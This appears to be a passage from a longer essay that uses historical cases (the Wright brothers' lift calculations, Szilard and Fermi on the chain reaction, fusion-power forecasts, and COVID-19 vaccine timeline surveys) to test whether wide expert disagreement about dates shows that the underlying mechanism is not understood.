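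A flying machine is level when its centre of pressure, the point where the upward push of the air effectively acts, is in line with its centre of gravity. Keeping it level is difficult in practice because every gust moves the centre of pressure. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made about 2,000 glides, brought the two back into line by swinging his body, until he died in a crash in 1896. The Wrights instead twisted the wings, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and lifted more. Because this method drew its force from the wind, it could work on machines too large to balance with a pilot's weight.

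Part of the spread came from a real dispute about the mechanism. Langley and Hiram Maxim concentrated on power, while Lilienthal, Chanute and the Wrights concentrated on gliding. The glider builders also disagreed among themselves. In *Chanute Experiments*, Chanute's ideal was a machine whose wings restored its balance automatically, so the operator only had to steer and land. The Wrights deliberately built a machine that would not right itself and left the balancing to the pilot.

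### Newcomb's scaling argument

Newcomb argued from geometry. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the weight. Newcomb concluded that the smallest machines would fly first, and that a watchmaker would build the first successful one, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

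The geometry is correct, and the Wrights had run into the problem as boys, when their larger copies of a toy helicopter flew worse than the small ones. But the geometry does not show where the limit lies. Lift increases with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can carry its load by flying about 41% faster. That takes much more power, but engines were getting lighter for the power they produced. According to Chanute, the lightest steam engines had fallen from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years.

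Builders also don't have to enlarge every part in proportion. The Wrights stretched cloth over a light frame and braced it with struts and wires, as in a bridge. Between 1900 and 1901 they increased their glider's wing area from 165 to 308 square feet, and its weight rose from 52 to 98 pounds, so both grew by a little under 90%. If weight had grown as in Newcomb's example, the new glider would have weighed about 133 pounds. The pilot's weight doesn't change with the size of the machine, which puts very small machines at a disadvantage.

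Direct evidence against Newcomb's conclusion already existed when he published it. Langley's model had flown, and in 1894 Maxim had run an 8,000-pound machine along a track until the air carried its whole weight, although it tore up part of the guard rail and crashed. The scaling argument was a better objection to Langley's plan. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, Langley believed he only had to enlarge his successful model to carry a man. Chanute thought this must have made the full-sized machine very frail (*Popular Science Monthly*, 1904).

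### The missing lift

The Wrights calculated the lift of their 1901 glider with a standard formula:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × c.

Here k is the pressure, in pounds per square foot, of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat plate that faces it squarely. The number c is the wing's lift as a fraction of the pressure on such a plate of the same size. The usual value of k was 0.005, which engineers had taken from the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. Lilienthal's table gave a c of 0.545 for a curved wing tilted at 3 degrees. In a wind of 17 miles an hour, the glider should therefore have lifted

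0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds,

just enough for the glider and its pilot, who together weighed 240. In practice such a wind would not hold up even the empty glider at that angle. The lift was barely a third of the calculated amount.

In September 1901 Wilbur Wright suspected four causes for the shortfall in lift: the wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, k was at least 20% too high, Lilienthal's c was nearly 50% too high, and the upper and lower wings interfered with each other. Correcting the first three errors reduces the expected lift to about 42% of the original figure. Using the k of 0.0033 that the brothers soon settled on reduces it to 33%. That matches the observed lift, but the match must be partly luck, because the three errors then explain the whole shortfall without any interference between the wings.

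Experts at the time disagreed about these numbers. The Wright brothers later wrote in *The Early History of the Airplane* that recognised authorities differed by 50% on k, the simplest measurement in the subject. Some of the difference came from measuring under different conditions. In an October letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1901) discussed Chanute's statement that experimenters had found 0.005 in natural wind and 0.003 in still air. This disagreement was much more informative than the spread of dates because it showed which quantity somebody needed to measure again.

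That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end. Inside it they balanced a small model wing against a flat surface. Both were in the same wind, so any error in the wind speed or in k cancelled out. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* describes an early test of this kind, in which a curved surface at 4.75 degrees balanced a flat one of the same size at 9.5 degrees. The published tables implied that the flat one would have to be at more than 24 degrees. Taken at face value, this meant that the curved surface had about half the lift it should have had, though Wilbur warned that the formula for flat surfaces applied only to square ones.

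The brothers then measured nearly 50 shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5. They found that a square plate got a stronger push at 30 degrees than at 45, which seemed so odd that they doubted it. If it were true, they reasoned, a weathervane with two plates set 80 degrees apart would not point straight into the wind, but would swing round until one plate was at about 30 degrees and the other at about 50. They built the vane and it moved as they had predicted, which is good evidence of understanding.

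### The inference in 1901 and in 1903

| | September 1901 | October 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| **Lift** | Published figures overstated the glider's lift about threefold | The Wrights had their own measurements, which they had confirmed with a new glider |
| **Power** | Light engines existed, but there was no good theory of propellers | The Wrights had built an engine and calculated the shape of their propellers |
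| **Control** | Twisting the wings sometimes turned the glider the wrong way | A movable rudder had corrected this in nearly 1,000 glides |

In 1901, then, anyone who concluded from the disagreement that nobody understood powered flight would have been right, because nobody had all three parts. The Wrights later wrote that everyone, themselves included, had been "simply groping in the dark". Wilbur did not even know which parts were missing. He told the engineers in September that wings and engines were to some extent solved and that only balance remained.

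Over the next two years the brothers worked out what was missing. Propellers gave them the most trouble, because marine engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers argued for months, and often found that they had persuaded each other to switch sides and still disagreed. In this case the disagreement did reflect poor understanding, and it ended once they had a theory. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed.

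Public opinion in October 1903 was as divided as before. The *New York Times* thought flying machines were millions of years away. Newcomb asked how an aviator could ever stop, since speed alone keeps the machine up and a pilot who slows down must fall (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). But Wilbur Wright had already reported, in a 1901 talk that Langley's own Smithsonian reprinted, that the brothers had landed gliders at more than 20 miles an hour without injury to man or machine. His second paper, *Experiments and Observations in Soaring Flight* (1903), had appeared by August. According to Dayton History Books, a speech by Chanute about the Wrights' gliders had greatly revived interest in flying machines in France, where belief in them had been at its lowest.

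By October 1903 it was false that *nobody* understood flight, even though forecasts seemed to vary about as much as they had in 1901. The Wright brothers had nearly everything they needed, and on 17 December they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. The weaker claim, that the *typical* forecaster understood little about flying, was still true, as the arithmetic of spread and error would suggest.

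The problem of balance was still not quite solved in 1904, when the Wrights found that their machine sometimes rolled over in a turn whatever the pilot did. A forecast also depends on which milestone counts as flight. Clément Ader, a French engineer, had hopped 185 feet in a steam-powered machine in 1890, eight inches off the ground and with no means of control. A forecaster who counted that as flight could have said in 1901 that it had already happened.

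A reader in 1901 could have learned more by comparing what Newcomb and Wilbur Wright thought powered flight still needed. Newcomb thought it needed a new metal or a new force, and Wright thought it needed balance. Maxim's machine, built from ordinary materials, had already lifted itself and then failed because nobody could control it, which supported Wright's view.

Mastering the mechanism did not make Wilbur good at dates. After the brothers had flown, French rivals predicted that they would surpass them within three months. Wright, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, replied that an independent solution would take at least five years. The rivals were too optimistic, but Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris in January 1908, so Wilbur was probably too pessimistic again. (It is debatable how independent the French machines were, since their builders had read about the Wrights'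 gliders.)

### The chain reaction

Physicists disagreed about atomic energy for even longer. The radiochemist Frederick Soddy argued as early as 1909 that atoms could be a great source of power. Ernest Rutherford, who had worked with Soddy, said in 1933 that anyone who expected power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". Rutherford had a good reason, according to UnHerd, because experimenters had to fire so many protons to hit a single nucleus that they put in far more energy than they got out.

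That reasoning was right about the method physicists were using. According to the same essay, Leo Szilard thought of another method the next day. If each nucleus that split released neutrons that split other nuclei, the process would keep itself going. Neutrons have no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel them. But Szilard did not know which element would work. The answer came in the winter of 1938 to 1939, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split.

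Whether a chain reaction continues depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If that number is 1.1, a single fission leads to about 14,000 in the hundredth generation. If it is 0.9, the reaction dies out. Two physicists who agree about how the process works can therefore disagree about whether a reaction will continue, if one estimates the number at slightly above 1 and the other at slightly below.

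Szilard and Enrico Fermi were in roughly this position in 1939. By Szilard's later account, Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. They therefore disagreed partly about how to act on a small probability, rather than about physics.

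Physicists settled the question by measuring how many neutrons uranium released and how many were lost. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team started a self-sustaining reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. About one in ten events that deserve a 10% probability should happen, so this success does not show that 10% was a bad estimate in 1939.

The bomb was twelve years away in 1933 and about six years away when Fermi gave Rabi his estimate, so the disputes did not show that it was far off. Anyone who took the later dispute to mean that it was decades away would have been badly wrong. Nobody in 1933 could have allowed for the discovery of fission, which affected every forecast at once. After that discovery, the dispute narrowed to a quantity that a well-funded team could measure in a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that physicists could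 not build a bomb while they were still arguing about the basics, but such arguments can end quickly, and their existence is little help in estimating when they will end.

UnHerd concludes, more modestly, that a layperson who heard both Soddy and Rutherford should have been very uncertain. This is in line with Russell's rule for non-experts.

### Famous mistakes as a sample

These forecasts by Kelvin, Newcomb and Rutherford are famous because they were wrong. If eminent scientists dismiss 200 proposed inventions and ten later work, the scientists were right 95% of the time. But someone who looks only at dismissals of inventions that now exist will find that all ten were wrong.

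Flight and the chain reaction can still refute the claim that wide disagreement always means nobody understands the mechanism, because in both cases somebody did. But they don't show how common such cases are, and the likelihood ratio depends on that. Estimating it would also require counting the disputes in which nobody understood the mechanism and the idea came to nothing, and few books have been written about those.

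Forecasts that came true are also easy to forget. In a book published in English in 1894, the retired Dutch engineer Fijnje concluded that somebody would soon solve mechanical flight. In his 1901 article, Newcomb also mocked an attempt, funded by Congress, to make it rain in Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky. He sided with the scientists who had correctly called the idea absurd.

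## Fusion power

The first working fission reactor came less than four years after the discovery of fission. Hans Bethe explained in 1939 how fusion, the joining of light nuclei, powers the sun, but nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. Temming recalls in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* that in 1968 the physicist David Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that. Forecasts published since 1985 have ranged from 8 years to 86.

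### The reaction and its conditions

Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. One nucleus of each fuses with the other to form a helium nucleus and a neutron, which carries about 80% of the energy released. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only at very high speeds, which in practice means heating the fuel to more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons.

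The neutrons escape, but the helium nuclei stay behind and heat the plasma. If this heating replaces all the heat that leaks out, the plasma keeps itself hot. Let n be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature (expressed as an energy), R a measure of how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and E the energy each helium nucleus carries. The confinement time τ is the plasma's heat divided by the rate at which it leaks away. With equal amounts of deuterium and tritium, the plasma stays hot if

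(n/2)² × R × E ≥ 3nT / τ, which means that n × τ ≥ 12T / (R × E).

At about 170 million degrees, the right-hand side is roughly 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A machine that uses magnets to hold 10²⁰ nuclei in each cubic metre must therefore confine them for about two seconds. A laser that squeezes a pellet of fuel to 10³¹ nuclei per cubic metre needs to confine them for 20 trillionths of a second.

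This counts as understanding a mechanism, because physicists can work out what would happen if they changed a part. If they halve the density, for example, they have to double the confinement time. They can also compare fuels. According to the Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), every alternative to deuterium and tritium then under consideration needed at least ten times the n × τ and five times the temperature.

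The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, is the only machine that has produced more fusion energy than it delivered to its fuel. It did so in December 2022, though its managers had hoped to reach ignition in 2010. In 2016 a government report still described success with the existing equipment as a question of "if" and not "when", according to Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*. Gilinsky (2024), in *What's fueling the commercial fusion hype?*, calculates that the 2022 output was only about 1% of the input when the energy needed to make the laser light is included. Engineers therefore distinguish scientific gain, which compares fusion energy with the energy that enters the fuel, from the engineering gain that a power station needs, which counts all the energy the plant consumes.

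### What nobody has shown how to do

The formula gives the confinement time a plasma needs, but it doesn't show how to build a machine that achieves it. Turbulence carries heat out of a plasma, and physicists have little experience with plasmas that mostly heat themselves. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, Arianna Gleason of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory lists turbulence, instabilities and the behaviour of the helium nuclei among the things physicists still need to understand better.

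Gleason considers materials the biggest obstacle, because the parts around the plasma have to survive years of heat and radiation. Laser fusion would also need to fire much faster. The National Ignition Facility fires one to three times a day, and a power plant would need about ten shots a second, or 864,000 a day.

A plant also has to make its own tritium, which is very rare in nature. Engineers plan to surround the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons are lost, so the lithium blanket also needs a material that multiplies them. Nobody has yet bred and recycled tritium at the rate a commercial plant would need. Even a plant that did all this might produce electricity too expensive to sell.

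Experts disagree about which of these problems matters most. Shutaro Takeda, who co-founded a fusion engineering company, says it is the difficulty of making all the parts work together. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs another fusion company, blames a lack of money and says researchers are very confident that the physics allows some designs to produce net energy. Gilinsky, a sceptic, thinks scientists do not yet know whether controlled fusion can do useful work. This disagreement is deeper than one about dates, but none of them disputes how deuterium and tritium fuse.

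### Forty years of forecasts

For *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how far off fusion was. They fitted one curve to the estimated years until a demonstration plant first sends fusion power to the grid, and another to the estimated years until a commercial plant. The first curve peaked in 2006, at 29.2 years, and the second in 2001, at 53 years.

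They conclude that fusion is no longer always 30 years away. By their curve, a demonstration plant was 19.3 years away three decades ago, 28.3 two decades ago, 27.8 one decade ago and 17.8 at the end of the period. The progress looks less impressive when these waits are converted into dates, which are about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040, counting back from 2022. The expected date slipped by nearly three decades between 1992 and 2012. It then stopped slipping, which is an improvement, but it did not move earlier.

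The data are weak. At least a dozen entries repeat some version of the joke that fusion is always 30, 40 or 50 years away. One comes from a book written to dispel that notion, but the analysis still counts it as a forecast of 50 years. Takeda and colleagues defend this by arguing that authors choose which remarks to quote, so a quotation reflects the author's own feelings. That seems doubtful when an author quotes a joke to reject it.

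The straight-line trends are not statistically significant (p = 0.21 for demonstration plants and 0.17 for commercial ones). In the table of results, the expected wait shrinks by 2.5 years per decade for demonstration plants and by 4.3 for commercial plants, but one sentence in the text swaps the two slopes. The curved trends are significant, but only one forecast of a demonstration plant dates from before 2000, so there is little evidence for the apparent optimism of the early 1990s.

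Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with 60 years in the field, remembers a different pattern, in which the reactor was 10 years away when research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20 years old, and so on (Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*). If that were accurate, it would support the conclusion that nobody understands the mechanism, since anybody could make such forecasts from a calendar. But it is one person's recollection, and the collected forecasts don't fit it well. Between 2002 and 2022, the expected wait for a demonstration plant fell by about ten years, whereas Turchi's pattern implies that it should have risen by 20.

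### How much of the spread comes from the milestone

The table of quotations allows a rough estimate of how much of the spread arose because people were forecasting different plants. The forecasts made from 2003 to 2006 suit this purpose because they are close together in time and cover both milestones. With each range replaced by its midpoint, they give twelve numbers.

| Milestone | Years away | Mean |
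|---|---|---|
| Demonstration plant | 20, 20, 30, 30, 46 | 29.2 |
| Commercial plant | 20, 47, 50, 50, 50, 70, 81 | 52.6 |

The mean of all twelve is 42.8 years. The squared distances from it add up to 4,270, which splits into a part between the two milestones and a part within them. The part between them is

5 × (29.2 − 42.8)² + 7 × (52.6 − 42.8)² ≈ 1,593,

using unrounded means. The part within them is 453 for demonstration plants plus 2,224 for commercial plants, or 2,677. The milestone therefore accounts for 1,593 / 4,270, or about 37% of the variance. If someone had divided the same twelve numbers into groups of five and seven at random, the average share would have been 9%.

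The result depends heavily on one entry, the commercial forecast of 20 years. The source article gives "at least 20 years", which is a lower limit, not a best guess. Without this entry, the milestone's share rises to 61%. Removing the two entries that merely repeat the joke lowers the share only slightly, to 36%. The twelve numbers are also not fully independent, since three come from a single article.

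The same calculation for 2019 to 2022 gives a share of about 27%. By then the overall standard deviation had fallen from about 19 years to about 6. Forecasters may have learned something, but they may also have been repeating the same few official targets.

### One plan, five dates

Much of the remaining spread could come from different assumptions about funding. In 1976 planners at the Energy Research and Development Administration, which ran the American fusion programme, described five levels of effort and forecast a date for a demonstration reactor under each. The last column below shows each level's total cost divided by the number of budget years.

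| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost (1978 dollars) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | Perhaps never | not given | not given |
| II. Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million |

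Two physicists could have agreed with this whole plan and still answered "1993" and "never", because one expected Congress to fund it generously and the other did not. The slower programmes were not cheaper overall. Level II cost more than level IV because it had to pay for laboratories and staff for twelve more years.

The planners also estimated how the choice of machine would affect the date. At level III, the earliest demonstration reactor was a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber, in 1998. If tokamaks disappointed, a machine that trapped plasma between magnetic "mirrors" could follow in about 2004, and other designs in about 2007. So physics and engineering results could move the date by nine years at a fixed budget, while changes in the budget could move it by fifteen years or postpone it for ever. The planners thought they had 21 problems to solve, and classed four as physics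 and 17 as engineering.

In 1980 President Carter signed a law that made it a national goal to have a fusion demonstration plant by the turn of the century. Funding fell far short of what was needed. Gilinsky puts total American spending on fusion at $35 billion by 2024. If that figure is in today's dollars, it is about half of what level III would have cost over 21 years, after adjusting for the nearly fivefold rise in prices since 1978.

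Nobody can therefore say that the forecast of 1998 was wrong, since its condition was never met. That is convenient for the people who made it, but ITER gives reason to doubt the forecast. This experimental tokamak, which 35 countries are building in France, has had plenty of money. According to Gilinsky, its planners expected to finish it in 2016 for $6 billion, and by early 2024 the estimate was about $22 billion. That year its managers put off the start of research to 2034. With more money, the planners of 1976 would probably have got further but still run late.

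### Companies and public programmes

Private companies now promise fusion much sooner than most public programmes have. The public dates in this table come from 2019–2022 publications that Takeda and colleagues cite, and the company dates are from 2026.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | Plant begins "initial operations" | 2028 |
| Helion | Plant reaches full power | 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
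| 71% of fusion companies | First plant anywhere delivers commercial electricity | By the 2030s |
| British programme | Prototype plant operates | 2040 |
| US National Academies | Pilot plant operates | 2040 |
| European programme | Demonstration plant operates | 2050s |

The 71% comes from a survey of 56 companies reported in Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). The article presents it as growing confidence, because in 2021 just over two-thirds of companies expected fusion electricity in the 2030s. But the figure was 84% in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. The companies may have become less confident since 2025, or they may have answered a harder question, since the 2025 figure was for fusion electricity on the grid and the 2026 figure was for "commercial" electricity.

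Even the word "plant" is ambiguous. SolarQuarter (2026) reports that 28 companies expect their first pilot plants to operate between 2030 and 2035, but only 16 expect to achieve net engineering gain in those years. Some companies therefore seem to be planning pilot plants that will at first use more energy than they produce.

Helion, an American company with a contract to supply Microsoft, has changed its milestones as the dates approached. It once expected its Polaris prototype to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. In July 2025 a spokesperson still expected it to produce electricity that year (S&P Global, *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant*, 2025). *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) points out that in 2026 Helion changed its stated goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires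 only that some fusion energy becomes electricity.

The company also removed from its website a prediction that its first commercial plant would produce electricity by 2028. It now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining them. An executive said over the summer that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. The forecast is still for 2028, but the milestone is much easier.

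Other developers have been more cautious. Commonwealth Fusion Systems applied in June 2026 to connect a plant to the grid in the 2030s (August, *Less Than 10 Years?*, 2026). In late August, it was still explaining why it expected its SPARC machine to be the next to achieve net fusion energy (Shankland, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026).

### What incentives explain

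Forecasts of early dates attract investors. Neuhauser writes that bold claims helped Helion raise $1.5 billion. Helion's funding round grew again in September 2026, a week after the report about its changed milestones (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised $1 billion that summer, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). People can then treat the investment as evidence for the forecasts that attracted it. Gilinsky describes a former energy secretary who drew confidence from the $5 billion that private investors had committed, though enthusiastic physicists had presumably convinced those investors.

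This incentive pushes all the companies towards early dates, unlike a contest for publicity, which rewards forecasters for standing apart. It can therefore help explain the gap between companies and public programmes, but not much of the spread among the companies. Selection probably explains part of the gap too, since somebody who expects fusion in 2070 is unlikely to found a fusion company. Public forecasters have incentives too. In 2022 the American energy secretary spoke of the president's goal of commercial fusion within a decade, which was earlier than many companies' dates.

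Incentives also can't show whether a particular machine will work, because a company would want to announce an early date either way. Judging that requires looking at the physics. Helion plans to have the expanding plasma push back against the magnetic field and so drive current directly through the surrounding coils, instead of boiling water. The company claims this can recover more than 95% of the energy as electricity (Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*).

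A simplified energy balance shows why the percentage matters. Suppose the machine puts 100 units of energy into the plasma, fusion adds G units, and the machine turns a fraction r of the total back into electricity. It breaks even when r × (100 + G) = 100. Fusion therefore has to add about 5 units if r is 95%, 25 if r is 80%, and 150 if r is 40%, which is roughly the efficiency of a steam turbine.

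Two plasma physicists published objections to Helion's approach in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel nuclei probably would not stay much hotter than the electrons around them in a power plant, as Helion's design requires. Helion replied that it can recover energy more efficiently than past estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool. This is a real dispute about a mechanism, and measurements of the losses and the two temperatures could settle much of it. (Nicolas admits to being on the pessimistic side about every company's reactor.)

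Disputes like this one concern particular machines and account for only part of the spread in forecasts of fusion power. Most of the spread seems to come from the choice of milestone, assumptions about money and the difficulty of the engineering. Physicists understood the fusion reaction despite this spread, but nobody knew how to build an affordable power plant.

The companies' agreement that fusion will arrive in the 2030s is not good evidence that they know how to build a fusion power plant, because they agree much less about which machine will produce it. In the 2026 survey, 48% of them were using magnetic fields to hold the plasma, 21% were compressing their fuel rapidly, usually with lasers, and the rest were trying other methods.

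## Vaccines

Forecasts for two vaccines can test the reverse inference, that agreement among experts shows understanding. In the summer of 2020, vaccine experts largely agreed about when a COVID-19 vaccine would be ready, and it arrived a few months earlier than they expected. In 1984, American health officials hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. As of 2026, no vaccine reliably prevents infection with HIV, the virus that causes AIDS.

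### The survey of June 2020

*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers of 28 experts, who had typically worked with vaccines for 25 years. Most were academics, and 20 worked in Canada. Each gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three milestones in the United States or Canada. The table shows their typical answers, as given in McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*, next to the outcomes.

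| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 participants reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | 9 November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | Mid-December 2020 |
| The general public can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | Late spring 2021 |

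The survey had no question about authorisation, which came between the first two milestones. American regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020, and health workers began to receive it a few days later.

Stephen Broomell, one of the researchers, said the experts were "largely in agreement about the timeline". But each expert was also quite uncertain. The 13 months between the soonest and latest dates for public availability are a typical expert's own range, not a measure of disagreement among experts.

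The first two milestones came before the experts' typical soonest dates, and the third came at about the soonest date or a little before it. Nearly all of the error came from a single date, that of the first large trial's results, which makes it less damning than three separate mistakes would be. The experts expected those results to take more than eight months, but they took a little over four. The experts also expected people at high risk to get a vaccine within about a month of the results, and everybody else six months after that. The actual intervals were about five weeks and five months.

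The error also looks small compared with the usual pace of vaccine development. According to *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine*, a new vaccine takes over ten years on average, and even the accelerated Ebola vaccine took five. The experts expected the public to have a COVID-19 vaccine in about 15 months, so they clearly knew that development would be much faster than usual.

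*Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) compared the experts with about 2,000 members of the public. The median American expected a vaccine for the general public in August 2021 and the median Canadian in September, so the medians alone did not distinguish the public from the experts. But more than half of the laypeople's best guesses fell outside the range between the experts' typical soonest and latest dates. In this case the people who knew more did agree more, which gives some support to inferring poor understanding from wide disagreement.

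How much experts agree also depends on who counts as an expert. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, an international survey from 2020, 23.2% of doctors thought there would never be a useful vaccine. If all doctors counted as experts, expert forecasts would have ranged from a few months to never.

### What the experts understood

The coronavirus enters human cells by attaching its spike protein to a receptor on the cell's surface. Antibodies that stick to the spike can block this, so a vaccine has to expose the immune system to the spike, or part of it, before infection. Scientists could start designing one as soon as China published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020.

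Researchers still disagreed about some details. Some wanted to use the whole protein, while others thought it more efficient to use only the part that attaches to the receptor. Researchers also worried that antibodies might make lung disease worse, as had happened with experimental vaccines against two related viruses, SARS and MERS. In June 2020, according to *COVID-19 vaccines*, a history of the episode, the physicians Emanuel and Offit warned that antibodies made protection more likely but did not prove it. So experts knew what the vaccine had to do and could name the gaps in their explanation.

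Kane and colleagues' experts agreed about dates, but they were much less sure how well a vaccine would work. They typically gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would find no benefit, but they disagreed considerably, with the middle half of their answers running from 23% to 51%.

McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, collected density forecasts from 10 scientists and 11 forecasters with excellent records on the forecasting site Metaculus. They averaged these into a single forecast each month from June to September 2020. In August, the combined forecast's median was that a vaccine with emergency authorisation would reduce the number of cases by 50%. The Pfizer vaccine reduced it by 95%.

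The panel's forecasts for different types of vaccine suggest where it went wrong. Some vaccines use a harmless virus to carry the gene for the spike into cells. The panel thought an efficacy of 60% most likely for these, and the reported figure was 66.9% (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, 2022, *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, published version). For vaccines made of DNA or RNA, such as Pfizer's, it thought 65% most likely, and it expected vaccines made of viral protein to do best. RNA vaccines were new, so the panel had no record of success or failure to go by. It was nearly right about the vaccines that use a harmless virus but badly underestimated the RNA vaccines, although both target the spike.

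### Forecasts of approval

McAndrew and colleagues also asked when regulators would approve a vaccine. The wording of the question changed during the summer.

| Forecast made in 2020 | Milestone | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Approval in the US or the EU | May 2021 | December 2020 |
| July | Approval in the US or the EU | April 2021 | December 2020 |
| August | US emergency authorisation | February 2021 | December 2020 |
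| September | US emergency authorisation | January 2021 | December 2020 |
| August | Full US approval | July 2021 | August 2021 |
| September | Full US approval | October 2021 | August 2021 |

McAndrew and colleagues call the forecasts of approval accurate, which is fair for the later ones. The forecasts from June and July put approval four or five months too late, about as late as those of Kane and colleagues' experts. The later forecasts probably improved partly because of news, such as the start of Moderna's large trial on 27 July, and partly because the later question was more specific.

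"Approval" could mean either of two American regulatory decisions, which turned out to be more than eight months apart. The panel's September forecasts put them about nine months apart, so it understood the regulators well. But if a survey had asked only when a vaccine would be "approved", two experts with identical beliefs could easily have given dates nine months apart because each had a different decision in mind.

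In October 2020 the Center for Global Development, a think tank, published a more pessimistic forecast. For *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) asked 16 experts how likely each type of vaccine was to pass each stage of testing, and how long the stages would take. They then simulated thousands of possible futures. In these simulations, the chance of an approved vaccine was less than 2% in 2020, 50% by the end of April 2021 and 85% by the end of 2021.

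The model's forecast covered conditional approval by a strict regulator, which the EU gave on 21 December, about two months after publication. The probability of this under the model was less than 2%. The forecast excluded emergency authorisation, so the American decision of 11 December does not count against it.

The interviews may have made the experts agree more than they otherwise would have. McDonnell and colleagues showed them how long earlier vaccines had taken and how often they had succeeded. They also showed the last eight experts the average and range of the first eight experts' estimates. This is a sensible way to help people who have to put numbers on something unfamiliar, but it pulls their answers together without teaching them anything about the virus. If the history of slower vaccines misled one of them, it probably misled the rest in the same direction. (Kane and colleagues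 found many of their experts through one researcher's contacts, who may have shared assumptions too.)

Even so, the experts disagreed enough to change the model's results substantially. The estimated chance that every vaccine then in development would fail was less than 1% with the average inputs, but almost 20% with the more pessimistic experts' inputs.

### Why the dates were hard to forecast

The timing of the first results depended partly on how fast the epidemic spread. In a large vaccine trial, half the volunteers typically get the vaccine and half get a placebo, and the researchers wait until enough volunteers have fallen ill. This takes half as long if infections double. Immunologists have no special ability to predict how many people will catch a virus next autumn.

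The wait also depends on how well the vaccine works. If 20 volunteers have fallen ill and the efficacy is 95%, about 19 will be in the placebo group and one in the vaccinated group. A useless vaccine would do that well only about once in 50,000 trials. With an efficacy of 50%, the cases will divide about 13 to 7, and a useless vaccine would do at least that well about one time in eight. Real trials wait for more than 20 cases, but experts who expected an efficacy of 50% had reason to expect a longer wait. Some of the error about the date may therefore have come from the error about efficacy, and so from an incomplete understanding of the vaccines.

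Manufacturing and regulation were more clearly separate from the biology. Companies made doses during the trials, with governments bearing much of the financial risk, so doses were ready to ship as soon as regulators approved them. McAndrew and colleagues' panel seems to have underestimated this preparation. In July it expected approval in April 2021, but did not expect 100,000 people to have received an approved vaccine until September 2021.

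Regulators also worked unusually fast. According to *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment of COVID-19 Vaccines Using the Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, American and European emergency reviews took 21 days on average. McAndrew and colleagues suspect that political pressure influenced two changes in the panel's forecasts. Between the August and September surveys, President Trump said that a vaccine might be approved before the November election. The panel's median date for emergency authorisation then moved about a month earlier, while its date for full approval moved more than three months later.

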